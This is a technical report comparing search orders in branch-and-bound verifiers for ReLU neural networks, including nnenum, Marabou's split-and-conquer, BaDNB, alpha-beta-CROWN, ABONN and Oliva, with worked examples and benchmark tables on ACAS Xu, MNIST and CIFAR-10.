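*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) compares depth-first and breadth-first search directly. Its tool, nnenum, pushes a whole set of inputs through the network one neuron at a time. It stores each set as a star set, which pairs a linear map with a region defined by linear inequalities. A linear layer changes only the map. If a ReLU's input can be both positive and negative within the set, nnenum splits the set in two, adding one inequality to the region of each part. After the last neuron, it checks whether the resulting output set overlaps the unsafe outputs. The sets are exact, so any overlap contains a real violation.

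Each set that reaches the output corresponds to one path, a combination of ReLU states that some input produces. The two-ReLU network from the worked example has three paths, because no input turns on both a and b.

In nnenum, depth-first search means processing the set that has advanced furthest through the network, and breadth-first search means processing the one that has advanced least. The original version of the method worked layer by layer, which is close to breadth-first. Bak and colleagues tested depth-first search because tools that check finite-state systems use it more often. On 180 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of ten minutes each, breadth-first search solved about 90 and depth-first search about 120.

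Bak and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to false properties, where depth-first search could often find a violation quickly and stop. When the property was true, the two orders took similar time. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) reports counterexamples for 45 of the same 180 queries, which is enough to explain the whole gain of about 30.

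This comparison is unusually favourable to depth-first search. Under breadth-first search, all the sets move through the network together, so nnenum checks its first output only after it has enumerated nearly every path. On one ACAS Xu property with 338,600 paths, it would by then hold almost that many sets in memory. Breadth-first search would be at less of a disadvantage in a verifier that tests real inputs along the way.

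The result also comes from small networks. Bak and colleagues considered path enumeration the wrong approach for larger image networks because they have too many paths. By the time of *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), nnenum combined its exact sets with several levels of approximation.

### An unlucky first choice

The main objection to depth-first search is that backtracking changes the latest decision first and the earliest one last, even though the verifier makes the earliest decision with the loosest bounds and that decision affects the largest part of the tree. If the first child contains no counterexample but is hard to prove safe, the search has to finish that child's entire subtree before it looks at the second.

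Suppose the root has two children, A and B. There are 1,000 nodes beneath A, but the only counterexample lies under B. B's first child is C, C's first child is D, and the verifier finds the counterexample at D. The verifier computes each node's bounds when it reaches that node.

If the search enters A first, it processes 1,005 nodes: the root, A, the 1,000 nodes beneath A, and finally B, C and D. If it enters B first, it processes 4. At two seconds per node, roughly the time that Bunel and colleagues' linear programs took on a convolutional network, the first order takes more than half an hour and the second takes 8 seconds. Choosing the first child at random gives an average of 504.5 nodes.

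Breadth-first search would process at most 12 nodes here, because D is only three levels below the root. If D were deeper than every node under A, breadth-first search would first have to process all of A's subtree and any other open nodes above D on B's side.

Something similar can happen in practice. On ACAS Xu property 7, whose input region is the entire input space, nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation. It took 5,948 seconds with 12 parallel threads, while Neurify took 804. On property 8, which is also false, nnenum took only 0.7 seconds and Neurify 64. These times show how widely the time to a first violation can vary for a single tool, but they do not prove that an early choice trapped nnenum, since the two tools differ in much more than their search order.

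### Restarts and child order

A restart abandons the current branch and begins again at the root, usually with different choices. SAT solvers have long relied on restarts, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) brought them to neural network verification with NeuralSAT, described in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. NeuralSAT combines restarts with clause learning, which records combinations of splits that cannot occur together, so a new attempt does not have to repeat all the old work.

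In the example with A and B, suppose the verifier tosses a coin to choose the first child and restarts after ten nodes. Half of the attempts enter B and succeed at the fourth node, while the rest explore ten nodes under A and fail. On average, one attempt fails before the first success, so the search takes 10 + 4 = 14 nodes instead of 504.5. This assumes that only the choice at the root matters. Each lower level at which the verifier also had to guess correctly would halve the chance of success.

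With a fixed limit of ten nodes, however, the verifier would never prove a true property whose tree has more than ten nodes, so the limit has to grow. If it doubles after every attempt, the total number of nodes visited stays below three times the size of the full tree, even when the verifier keeps nothing from one attempt to the next.

Marabou's portfolio mode is a parallel version of the same idea. Every worker attempts the whole query with a different random seed, so DeepSoI takes different steps in each. If the seeds also randomized the order of A and B, four workers would all enter A first in only one run out of sixteen, on average.

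The other way to avoid a bad branch is to choose the first child more carefully. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues use a quantity they call polarity. For an unstable ReLU whose input lies between l and u, it is

p = (u + l)/(u − l).

The polarity p is close to 1 when nearly all of the range is positive and close to −1 when nearly all of it is negative. The verifier enters the "on" child first if p is positive and the "off" child first if it is negative. For example, with a range from −2 to 1, p is −1/3, so "off" comes first. The reasoning is that the child with the wider range is more likely to contain a counterexample. This is a rule of thumb, because the computed range may be much wider than the values that real inputs produce, and few inputs may produce values in the wider part.

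### Split-and-conquer

Marabou can also divide a query among parallel workers, so that no single branch holds up the whole search. Wu and colleagues call this split-and-conquer. It works as follows:

1. Divide the query into as many parts as there are processors, and put them in a queue with a time limit for each.
2. Give the next part in the queue to an idle worker, which searches it with the ordinary solver.
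3. If the worker finds a counterexample, stop. If it proves the part safe, discard that part.
4. If the worker runs out of time, divide the part into four, multiply the time limit by 1.5 and put the new parts at the back of the queue.

The search is depth-first within each part, but workers take parts from the queue in order of arrival. In the example, two workers could take A and B at the same time, and the one on B would reach D after three nodes. With a limit of 20 nodes per part, even a single worker would leave A unfinished, move on to B and find the counterexample after 24 nodes in total, including the root.

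When a worker times out, its effort on that part of the problem is largely wasted. Wu and colleagues prove that, with the settings above, fewer than a quarter of solver calls can time out when the property is true, because each timeout creates four new calls. But a call that times out uses its full time allowance, while others may finish immediately, so the share of wasted time can be much larger than a quarter.

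How the query is divided also affects how much parallel workers help. Wu and colleagues compare one split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds with another whose halves take 150 and 160. Both add up to 310 seconds of work, but two workers finish the first in 300 seconds and the second in 160. They therefore divide queries on ReLUs with polarity close to zero, where neither state is obviously easier. They also add a preliminary step, iterative propagation, in which the solver spends two seconds on each ReLU state that looks easy to rule out. If the solver proves that the state cannot lead to a counterexample, it fixes the ReLU in the other state for the rest of the search.

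They tested these methods on 680 queries about aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), aircraft taxiing and handwritten digits, allowing an hour for each. The first configuration in the table used one processor and the others used eight. "Mixed" means splitting on inputs for ACAS Xu and on ReLUs for the image networks.

| Configuration | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| No division, one processor | 85 | 382 |
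| Divide inputs | 98 | 318 |
| Divide on ReLUs | 101 | 453 |
| Mixed | 101 | 458 |
| Mixed, with child order by polarity | 105 | 461 |
| Mixed, with iterative propagation | 99 | 463 |
| Mixed, with both | 109 | 465 |

Splitting the problem by input range on eight processors proved fewer properties than running the ordinary solver on one. The loss came from the image networks. They have 128 to 2,048 inputs, so halving the range of one input settles very few ReLUs. Splitting on ReLUs avoided this problem.

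Ordering the children by polarity led to 4 more counterexamples on its own and 10 more when combined with iterative propagation. Nearly all of the gain came from the handwritten digits. On ACAS Xu, every parallel configuration found the same 45 counterexamples, and adding the polarity rule to the mixed configuration increased the total time for them from 4,884 to 5,480 seconds. The rule also guides how Marabou repairs a violated ReLU, which affects which ReLUs it splits on, so the gains in the table don't precisely measure the effect of child order alone.

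Wu and colleagues then ran split-and-conquer on a cloud service with up to 1,000 workers. On five of the hardest ACAS Xu queries, the running time fell at a steady rate as workers were added, up to more than a hundred. But all five properties were true, so the experiment measured how well the workers shared a large amount of necessary work, not how quickly they leave a branch with no counterexample.

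Other measurements were less favourable. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, ran each tool on four cores to check ACAS Xu property 3 for all 45 networks. Marabou took 19,466 seconds in total in its ordinary mode and 111,880 seconds in divide-and-conquer mode, as the same approach was then called. On property 4 the totals were 8,470 and 25,110 seconds.

Marabou still offers split-and-conquer, according to the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, July 2026). But a user who wants a proof that an independent program can check must turn it off, because Marabou cannot yet produce such proofs with it on.

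## The case for taking the worst bound first

Best-first search by lower bound always picks the open subproblem with the smallest lower bound, wherever it lies in the tree, so an early choice can't confine it to one child of the root. It also needs no rule for child order, because it adds both children to the frontier and ranks them by their bounds. Depth-first search has to decide which child to visit first, as Brown University's *CS149 Notes 13 BranchBound* point out.

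### The bound for the whole region

The global lower bound is the lowest of the lower bounds on the open subproblems. The margin cannot fall below it anywhere in the region, since every input lies either in an open subproblem or in a closed one, where the margin is positive. Only work on the subproblem with the lowest bound can raise the global bound, because splitting any other leaves the minimum unchanged.

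Suppose the root has a lower bound of −4 and splits into S (−3) and T (−1). S splits into U (−2) and V (−0.5). T splits into W (−0.8) and a part that closes at once, and U into Y (−0.6) and a part that also closes at once. V, W and Y each split into two parts that close. The table gives the global lower bound after each split. The depth-first search happens to enter T before S, and V before U.

| Splits so far | Worst bound first | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
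|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −2 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 7 | proved | proved | proved |

All three orders need seven splits, but taking the worst bound first never gives a lower global bound than the others after the same number of splits. The same is true of any tree in which a child's bound is never below its parent's and the search order does not affect how the verifier bounds or splits a given subproblem. To raise the global lower bound above some value t, a verifier has to split every subproblem whose bound is t or less. The ancestors of such a subproblem also have bounds of t or less, so until it is split, either it or one of its ancestors is on the frontier. Best-first search therefore splits all the subproblems with bounds of t or less before any with a higher bound, and so it passes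 t after the fewest possible splits. This holds for every t, so whenever the user interrupts the run, no other order could have produced a better bound with the same number of splits.

### What an interrupted run is worth

The verifier in *Beta-CROWN* can stop early and return the global lower bound, which is valid at any moment. One experiment, on two image networks with 100 test images, compared it with SDP-FO, a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is often tighter than a linear one but much slower to solve. *Beta-CROWN* ran for three minutes per image, while SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average, and the interrupted search gave the tighter bound throughout. This is good evidence for stopping branch and bound early, but *Beta-CROWN* did not test how much of the gain depends on the order in which nodes are selected.

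How useful the bound is depends on what the user wants to know. If the margin measures how far a controller stays inside a safety limit, a global lower bound of −0.5 proves that the controller never exceeds the limit by more than 0.5. If the user only wants to know whether the property holds, a bound of −0.5 is as inconclusive as one of −3.

*Beta-CROWN*'s algorithm also stops when the global lower bound and the best upper bound are within a small tolerance of each other. The minimum margin is then known to within that tolerance, even if its sign is still in doubt. A search order that raises the global lower bound quickly helps the algorithm stop sooner.

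### The fewest nodes in integer programming

An older argument for the same order comes from integer programming, which is optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers. As in ordinary optimisation, the pruning threshold in integer programming is the value of the best solution found so far.

Every search order has to split all the subproblems whose lower bounds are less than the true minimum, v, because no solution has a value below v and so the pruning threshold never drops below it. Best-first search never splits a subproblem whose bound is greater than v. Until the search finds an optimal solution, that solution lies in some open subproblem whose bound is at most v, so the lowest open bound, which best-first search takes next, is also at most v. Once the search finds the solution, the threshold becomes v and the search prunes every subproblem with a higher bound. Apart from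 subproblems whose bound equals v, best-first search therefore splits the smallest possible set.

Other orders can waste work while the threshold is still too high. Suppose the minimum is 3, the best solution so far has value 10, and the frontier holds two subproblems with bounds of 2 and 4. Best-first search explores the first subproblem, which contains the optimum, finds the solution with value 3 and prunes the second subproblem without splitting it. A depth-first search that enters the second subproblem first may have to search every descendant with a bound between 4 and 10, unless it finds a better solution on the way.

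As before, the result requires that bounds never fall from parent to child and that the order does not change the bounds or the splits. It also assumes that the verifier or optimiser prunes by bounds alone. *General B&B, and Its Relation to A∗ and AO∗* (1984) notes that writers use the name "branch and bound" for methods with different pruning rules. Some of these rules use dominance, which discards a subproblem when another is sure to contain a solution at least as good. With dominance, the order can affect which subproblems survive.

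Exploring few nodes also does not guarantee a short running time. Best-first search tends to stay near the top of the tree, where relaxations rarely produce a usable solution, so it may find its first good solution late. It also loses most of the time a solver saves by moving between neighbouring subproblems. Researchers in integer programming have therefore tried many other rules. In *A Computational Study of Search Strategies for Mixed Integer Programming*, Linderoth and Savelsbergh (1999) surveyed the earlier results and retested them because hardware and software had improved so much since.

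Some rules are compromises. IBM's solver CPLEX can pick the subproblem with the best estimated solution and switch at regular intervals to the one with the best bound. (In this literature, the "best bound" for a minimisation problem is the lowest, which this report calls the "worst bound".) The user sets the interval, and 0 means that CPLEX never makes this switch, according to IBM's *MIP strategy best bound interval*. Cyclic best-first search sorts the frontier into groups, for example by depth, and takes the best subproblem from each group in turn. Morrison (2014) gives new results for this method in *New Methods for Branch-and-Bound Algorithms*.

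### With the threshold fixed at zero

Taking the worst bound first loses most of its advantage in verification because the verifier prunes against 0 from the first step. Best-first search saves work in integer programming by not splitting subproblems that a later, lower threshold would have pruned, but a verifier's threshold never changes. When the property is true, every subproblem with a positive bound closes as soon as the verifier computes that bound, and every subproblem with a bound of 0 or less needs a split. The set of splits is therefore the same in any order, as with the seven splits in the table.

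The guarantee fails for a different reason when the property is false. The proof assumed that every order must split all the subproblems with bounds below the minimum, but a verifier can stop at the first input with a negative margin and leave those subproblems open. Suppose the frontier holds one subproblem with a bound of −5, which may come entirely from slack in the relaxation, and another with a bound of −1, which contains all the counterexamples. If the first has 200 descendants with bounds below −1, best-first search splits it and all 200 descendants before it reaches the second.

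Taking the worst bound first still has some merit here, because severe violations can lie only in subproblems with very low bounds. For example, an input with a margin of −3 can lie only in a subproblem whose lower bound is −3 or less. But a verifier needs to find only one violation, however slight.

Only the argument from the global lower bound holds fully. It applies to runs that stop before they reach an answer, and to users who can use the bound.

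### Selecting hundreds at a time

An important line of verifiers explicitly takes the worst bound first. Bunel and colleagues used this rule in BaBSR, their version of branch and bound for larger networks. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) extended the rule to graphics processors in a verifier named BaDNB.

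BaDNB keeps the processor busy by taking the B open subproblems with the lowest lower bounds together, where B ranges from 100 to 1,600 depending on the experiment. It splits one ReLU in each, then computes bounds for all 2B children in parallel. If the verifier also updates the ranges of the hidden neurons, one round can involve as many as 45,000 bound computations. BaDNB computes those ranges only at the root by default. This makes the bounds looser, but De Palma and colleagues found that visiting more subproblems in the same time compensated for this.

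In the tree with seven splits, a verifier that works in batches of two will split the root, then S and T, then U and W, and finally V and Y, finishing in four rounds instead of seven. After three splits the global lower bound is −2, compared with −1 when it takes one subproblem at a time, because it split T before T had the worst bound. The proof still takes seven splits, since T needed splitting anyway. An integer programming solver that worked in batches could waste splits, because a batch may include subproblems that a better solution would soon have pruned.

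In BaDNB the worst subproblem also determines how much time to spend on each bound. The verifier improves its bounds step by step, so it can stop after few steps and split sooner, or take more steps and split less. Splits tend to help less as the tree gets deeper. For each subproblem p, BaDNB keeps a running average of how much recent splits have raised the bound:

g(p) = w[l(p) − l(parent)] + (1 − w)g(parent),

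where l is the lower bound and w is a weight between 0 and 1. It then looks at g for the worst subproblem in the batch and moves to the slower, tighter setting when

g(p) < Δ · t₁/t₂.

Here Δ is the improvement from the tighter setting on a test subproblem four levels down, and t₁ and t₂ are the running times of the current and tighter settings. If the tighter setting gains 0.3 but takes three times as long, BaDNB switches to it once recent splits along the worst branch raise the bound by less than 0.1 on average.

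The branching rule in BaDNB, filtered smart branching, follows a similar logic. It shortlists ReLUs, computes quick bounds for both children of each split, and chooses the split whose worse child has the highest bound. If one split gives child bounds of −2.5 and +1, and another gives −1.5 and −1.2, it chooses the second. This raises the worst bound further, although the first split would have closed one child immediately.

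### The selection rule in α,β-CROWN

The papers behind α,β-CROWN are less explicit about order than De Palma and colleagues. In Xu and colleagues' algorithm, a step named "batch pick out" removes n subproblems from the frontier, or all of them if there are fewer than n, and selects a ReLU to split in each. *Beta-CROWN* uses a step with the same name and description. Neither algorithm specifies which n subproblems come first.

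Xu and colleagues present the step as a parallel improvement of BaBSR, which took the lowest bound first, so their algorithm may do the same. *Beta-CROWN* calls the step an extension of BaBSR or of filtered smart branching, but uses both names for branching rules, so the comparison may concern only the choice of ReLU. Both algorithms also recompute the global lower bound after every round, but a verifier can do that without a sorted list by scanning the whole frontier.

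The abbreviation "BFS" is also ambiguous, because it can stand for breadth-first or best-first search. It appears in neither algorithm, but a reader who sees it in other descriptions of branch and bound has to check whether the code takes subproblems from a plain queue, which makes the search breadth-first, or from a list sorted by score, which makes it best-first.

Current documentation does not resolve this either. MATLAB gained an interface to α,β-CROWN in its R2026a release, and MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists the settings. Users can choose the branching rule, the number of candidate splits it considers, whether to split inputs or neurons, and the batch size (64 by default), but not the order in which the verifier picks subproblems. An ACAS Xu example from MathWorks adopts a published α,β-CROWN configuration with a batch size of 1,000. So the published algorithms and this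 interface do not establish whether α,β-CROWN sorts its frontier by bound, or how often.

### How much choice a batch leaves

For many problems the selection order would make no difference, because the batch is larger than the frontier. *Beta-CROWN*, for example, used a batch size of 1,024 for six of its image networks. The search starts with one open subproblem, and if nothing closes, the frontier doubles each round. The verifier then takes the entire frontier in each of the first eleven rounds, for a total of 2,047 splits. In these rounds it works through the tree level by level, so best-first and breadth-first search are identical. Pruning prolongs this phase because it keeps the frontier small.

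In *Beta-CROWN*'s tests on the network with 3,756 ReLUs, the verifier with filtered smart branching averaged 41 branches per property over 100 properties, or about 4,100 in total. The frontier cannot exceed 1,024 subproblems until the verifier has made at least that many branches, so it can have exceeded that size for at most four properties. For the other 96 or more, every selection rule would have produced the same search.

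On harder problems, the verifier has more subproblems to choose from. *Beta-CROWN* averaged about 208,000 branches on the network with 3,172 ReLUs. If the frontier holds 100,000 subproblems, a batch of 1,024 takes roughly the worst 1% of them, so sorting by bound clearly changes which subproblems the verifier processes next. Sorting matters less with 2,000 on the frontier, because the batch takes about half of them. Memory also limits the batch size. *Beta-CROWN* had to reduce it to 8 on one residual network but could use 4,096 on some smaller networks.

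Xu and colleagues measured how batching affects running time by running their verifier with one subproblem at a time and then with batches, using the same graphics processor and method of computing bounds. The first three rows use the network with 3,172 ReLUs, and the times are averages.

| Problems | Batch size | One at a time | In batches | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 94 s | 12 s | 7.9 times |
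| Medium | 400 | 362 s | 42 s | 8.6 times |
| Hard | 400 | 1,384 s | 634 s | 2.2 times |
| Wider network | 200 | 737 s | 375 s | 2.0 times |
| Deeper network | 200 | 287 s | 82 s | 3.5 times |

The speed-ups are far below the batch sizes because early rounds do not fill a batch and a full batch takes longer than a single subproblem. The one-hour limit also makes the gain on the hard problems look smaller than it is. Even with batches, 13% of those properties timed out, and if each counts as a full hour, they contribute 468 seconds to the average of 634.

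Batching did not make up for poor bounds. When Xu and colleagues kept the batches but turned off the search for better slopes, the easy problems took 587 seconds on average, slightly longer than the 522 seconds BaBSR needed with linear programs and no batches. The bounds were so loose that the global lower bound rose too slowly.

Xu and colleagues give no node counts for the runs with one subproblem at a time, so we cannot tell from their figures whether batching led the verifier to split more subproblems. *Beta-CROWN* does report node counts, but in a comparison of different hardware. On the network with 3,756 ReLUs, the verifier took 47 seconds on one processor core and 5.7 seconds on a graphics processor, with an average of 41 branches on both. On the network with 3,172 ReLUs, the average rose from about 7,900 branches on the core to 208,000 on the graphics processor, while timeouts fell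 only from 4% to 3%. The average probably rose because a faster machine visits many more subproblems in the runs that reach the time limit. Neither Xu and colleagues nor *Beta-CROWN* compares worst bound first with another order at the same batch size, which would isolate the effect of the rule.

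## The case for going where a counterexample looks likely

When a property is false, a verifier that takes the worst bound first can waste many splits on subproblems whose bounds are low only because the relaxation is loose. Some verifiers instead estimate which open subproblem is most likely to contain a counterexample and work on that one next.

### Checking the likeliest wrong label first

An early version of this idea ordered labels instead of nodes in a search tree. A classifier with ten labels can get a picture wrong in nine ways, and the margin covers all nine at once. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) divides the question into nine checks, each covering the whole input region but only one wrong label. The network is robust exactly when it passes all nine, so a single failure is enough to disprove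 robustness.

Guo and colleagues found that the label most likely to fail is not always the runner-up on the unchanged image, which is the obvious one to check first. They instead compute a "label affinity" for each wrong label by symbolic interval propagation, the technique ReluVal uses to carry formulas forward, and check the labels in descending order of affinity. An existing verifier does each check. If it can't decide about one label, the program moves on to the next, because a later label may still yield a counterexample.

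Guo and colleagues added this ordering to four tools (MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ and DeepPoly) and measured speedups of up to 218 times. On a ten-label task, going straight to the right label saves at most eight of the nine checks, so order alone could give at most a ninefold speedup if all the checks took equally long. Either the skipped checks would have taken far longer than the one that failed, or the narrower question was easier to answer. The method doesn't change the order of the search within a check, so a hard label may still need a large search tree.

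### A score for every open subproblem

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, ranked the nodes of the tree itself. Their verifier, ABONN, gives each subproblem a score that they call its counterexample potentiality. Zhang and colleagues, whose team includes everyone who built ABONN, use the same formula in a verifier called Oliva:

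score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · ℓ/ℓ_min.

Here ℓ is the subproblem's lower bound and ℓ_min is the lowest such bound in the tree. The depth is the number of splits that led to the subproblem, and K is the number of ReLUs in the network. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and both verifiers set it to 0.5 by default. Since both bounds are negative, their ratio lies between 0 and 1, and so does the score.

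The formula has two exceptions. A subproblem with a positive lower bound scores −∞. If the relaxation produces a point that is a real counterexample, the subproblem scores +∞ and the search ends.

The formula includes the bound because a very low one means that the relaxation violates the property by a wide margin, which Fukuda and colleagues expect to correlate with a real violation. It includes depth because each split removes some slack, so a bound that is still negative after 20 splits is less likely to be an artefact than one that is negative after two. Both arguments are plausible, but neither team derives the score from a probability or reports how often high-scoring subproblems contained counterexamples.

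As the search goes deeper, the term depth/K grows while the term ℓ/ℓ_min usually shrinks, because bounds usually rise from parent to child. ℓ_min is therefore normally the bound at the root, where the ratio ℓ/ℓ_min starts at 1.

The formula also does not use the true margin at a candidate point, which the verifier already has from running that point through the network. Two subproblems with equal bounds and depths get the same score even if one has a margin of 0.01, which is a near miss, and the other has a margin of 5.

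### ABONN's tree search

Because the score may be misleading, ABONN does not always follow it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs, which puts most of its effort into promising branches but sometimes returns to neglected ones. Each round has three steps:

1. Start at the root and move down, choosing one child at every node that already has children.
2. At a node without children, split on the ReLU that the branching rule selects, then compute a lower bound and a score for each part.
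3. Replace the node's score with the higher of its two children's scores, and update every ancestor up to the root in the same way.

To choose a child in the first step, ABONN uses a formula called UCB1. It picks the child with the larger value of

R + c · √(2 ln N / n),

where R is the child's current score, n is the number of nodes in the child's subtree, N is the number in the parent's subtree, and c is a weight, 0.2 by default. After the updates in the third step, R equals the highest score among the unsplit subproblems beneath the child. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the search spends more time there.

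Suppose child A has a score of 0.6 and 91 nodes in its subtree, while child B has a score of 0.5 and 9 nodes, so the parent's subtree has 101 nodes. The bonus is about 0.06 for A and 0.20 for B. The totals are 0.66 and 0.70, so ABONN enters B despite its lower score. If neither score changes, A has the higher total after three more splits under B.

The search stops when the score at the root reaches −∞, meaning the verifier has proved every subproblem and the property is true, or +∞, meaning it has found a counterexample.

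### Greedy and annealed search in Oliva

Oliva has two variants. The greedy one drops the bonus and always moves to the child with the higher score. Each node stores the highest score beneath it, so the descent ends at the highest-scoring open subproblem in the tree. Greedy Oliva is therefore a best-first search with a new score, and ABONN would follow the same order if c were set to 0.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the greedy search on a small network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. The lower bound is −2.1 at the root, and −1.8 and −2 at its two children. First-come-first-served search splits both children and finds a counterexample in one of the four parts, after bounding seven subproblems. Oliva splits the child with −2 first, finds a counterexample directly below it, and stops after bounding five subproblems.

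Older rules could do as well as the new score in this example. Both children have the same depth and only their bounds distinguish them, so a verifier that took the worst bound first would make the same choice. First-come-first-served search would also have needed only five visits if it had happened to create the two children in the opposite order. Fukuda and colleagues' example for ABONN works in the same way, with bounds of −2.52 and −2.65, and also saves two visits.

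The second variant of Oliva borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes many random moves at first and fewer later. It keeps a "temperature" T, which starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. At each node on the way down, it computes

exp(−gap/T),

where the gap is the difference between the two children's scores. With this probability it chooses between the children by a coin toss, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher score. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the search enters the lower-scoring child about 45% of the time at the start, 38% after 100 rounds and 6.5% after 300. It never enters a closed child while the other is open, because the gap is then infinite.

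Randomness allows a failed search to be rerun along a different path, much as restarts do for depth-first search. Zhang and colleagues compared ABONN with repeated runs of the annealed variant on 34 false properties. Among those that took more than 300 seconds, ABONN often found no counterexample where one of the annealed runs did. In one case, ABONN still failed when they let it run past the 1,000-second limit. But the other comparisons were between several annealed runs and a single ABONN run, so part of the advantage may come from the extra computing time.

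### What the two verifiers solved

Both teams tested robustness to small pixel changes on two fully connected networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and three convolutional networks for colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds. Their main baseline was first-come-first-served search with the same bounding method and branching rule as the new verifier, so the comparison isolates the effect of search order well. The first table shows how many problems each method solved in the ABONN experiments.

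| Network | Problems | First come, first served | α,β-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, four layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |
| Total | 552 | 230 | 249 | 397 |

ABONN solved more problems than first-come-first-served search only on the CIFAR-10 networks, where it solved 248 and first-come-first-served solved 76. On the digit networks, ABONN solved 149 and first-come-first-served solved 154.

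The Oliva experiments used a larger set of problems and added NeuralSAT, the verifier with restarts and clause learning. The last column gives the median speedup of greedy Oliva over first-come-first-served search.

| Network | Problems | First come, first served | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealed | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 |
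| MNIST, four layers | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 |
| Total | 690 | 276 | 307 | 343 | 539 | 510 | 2.21 |

Greedy Oliva solved 162 digit problems, compared with 161 for first-come-first-served search, and 377 CIFAR-10 problems, compared with 115. It solved 271 problems that first-come-first-served search missed, and missed only 8 that first-come-first-served search solved. The annealed variant solved 11 problems that the greedy one missed, but missed 40 that the greedy one solved.

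The greedy variant of Oliva had speedups over first-come-first-served search ranging from 0.02 to 81, with a mean of 7.27. At the low end, it took about fifty times as long as the baseline on a problem for the four-layer digit network. If the baseline run behind the speedup of 81 reached the 1,000-second limit, Oliva needed about 12 seconds, and the true ratio could be higher. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues presents the maximum of about 80 as a speedup over the state of the art, but the baseline was first-come-first-served search, not α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT.

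The gains came mainly from false properties, as the design would suggest. On violations that both methods confirmed, greedy Oliva had a median speedup of about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. ABONN also found counterexamples on the deep network much sooner in many cases where first-come-first-served search timed out. For true properties, Oliva and first-come-first-served search took similar time.

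### How far this differs from worst bound first

These results show that an informed order can beat a plain queue. Neither team's main comparison included a verifier that takes the worst bound first, an older rule that Bunel and colleagues used in 2020, so the results do not show that the new score beats that rule.

The score formula contains both classic orders as special cases. With λ = 0 the depth term disappears and the subproblem with the lowest bound scores highest, so greedy Oliva takes the worst bound first. With λ = 1 only depth counts, so greedy Oliva takes the deepest open subproblem first and breaks ties at random, which is depth-first search with a random choice of first child.

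With the default of λ = 0.5, the search is very close to worst bound first, even though the two terms have equal weight, because depth/K is tiny while the ratio of bounds can vary from 0 to 1. The wide CIFAR-10 network has 6,244 ReLUs, so a subproblem 20 splits down has a depth/K of 20/6,244, or about 0.003.

Suppose the root of a tree for this network has a bound of −2. Subproblem P has a bound of −1.2 and lies 5 levels down, and subproblem Q has a bound of −1.1 and lies 25 levels down. Their scores are

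P: 0.5 × 5/6,244 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.300
Q: 0.5 × 25/6,244 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.277

so P comes first, as it would under worst bound first. Q would overtake it only if it lay more than 312 levels deeper than P. At the default setting, depth does little more than break near-ties. It counts for more on the two-layer digit network, which has only 512 ReLUs, but even there 20 levels add up to a depth/K of just 0.04.

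Zhang and colleagues tested values of λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems for the wide CIFAR-10 network. The average speedup over first-come-first-served search was highest at λ = 0.5, where it reached 4.69, and the lowest average was 3.39. Worst bound first (λ = 0) therefore achieved an average speedup of at least 3.39, and adding depth at the default weight improved on that by at most 38%.

Even that improvement is uncertain. A term that mostly breaks near-ties should rarely have such a large effect, and 25 problems are so few that one result can move the average. Greedy Oliva's largest speedup on this network was 68, and a single problem with that speedup adds 2.7 to an average over 25. Zhang and colleagues also used 0.5 in their main experiments on the same network, so the test does not show how well this value would work on new problems. Fukuda and colleagues likewise found that 0.5 worked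 best for ABONN on each of the three networks they plotted results for.

Depth-first search, the λ = 1 case, also achieved an average speedup of at least 3.39. Two very different rules were therefore both much faster than breadth-first search, so abandoning it seems to have mattered more on these problems than the choice of replacement. This agrees with the gain that Bak and colleagues found when they switched nnenum to depth-first order.

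The annealed variant's results support the same conclusion. More than half of the trees from first-come-first-served search had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. Each split adds two nodes, so a tree of 201 nodes takes 100 splits. After 100 rounds the temperature is still 0.37, and at such temperatures the annealed variant often ignores the score. It may therefore have followed the score only loosely in many of its runs, yet it solved 510 problems, compared with 539 for the greedy variant, and its median speedup was 2.18, compared with 2.21.

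Zhang and colleagues also varied the cooling rate on the wide CIFAR-10 network. The annealed variant beat the greedy one on average when the temperature fell by only 0.1% per round, the slowest rate they tried. At that rate the temperature is still 0.61 after 500 rounds, and a search choosing between children with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 enters the lower-scoring one 42% of the time. They attribute the result to thorough early exploration, but this was also the setting that relied least on the score.

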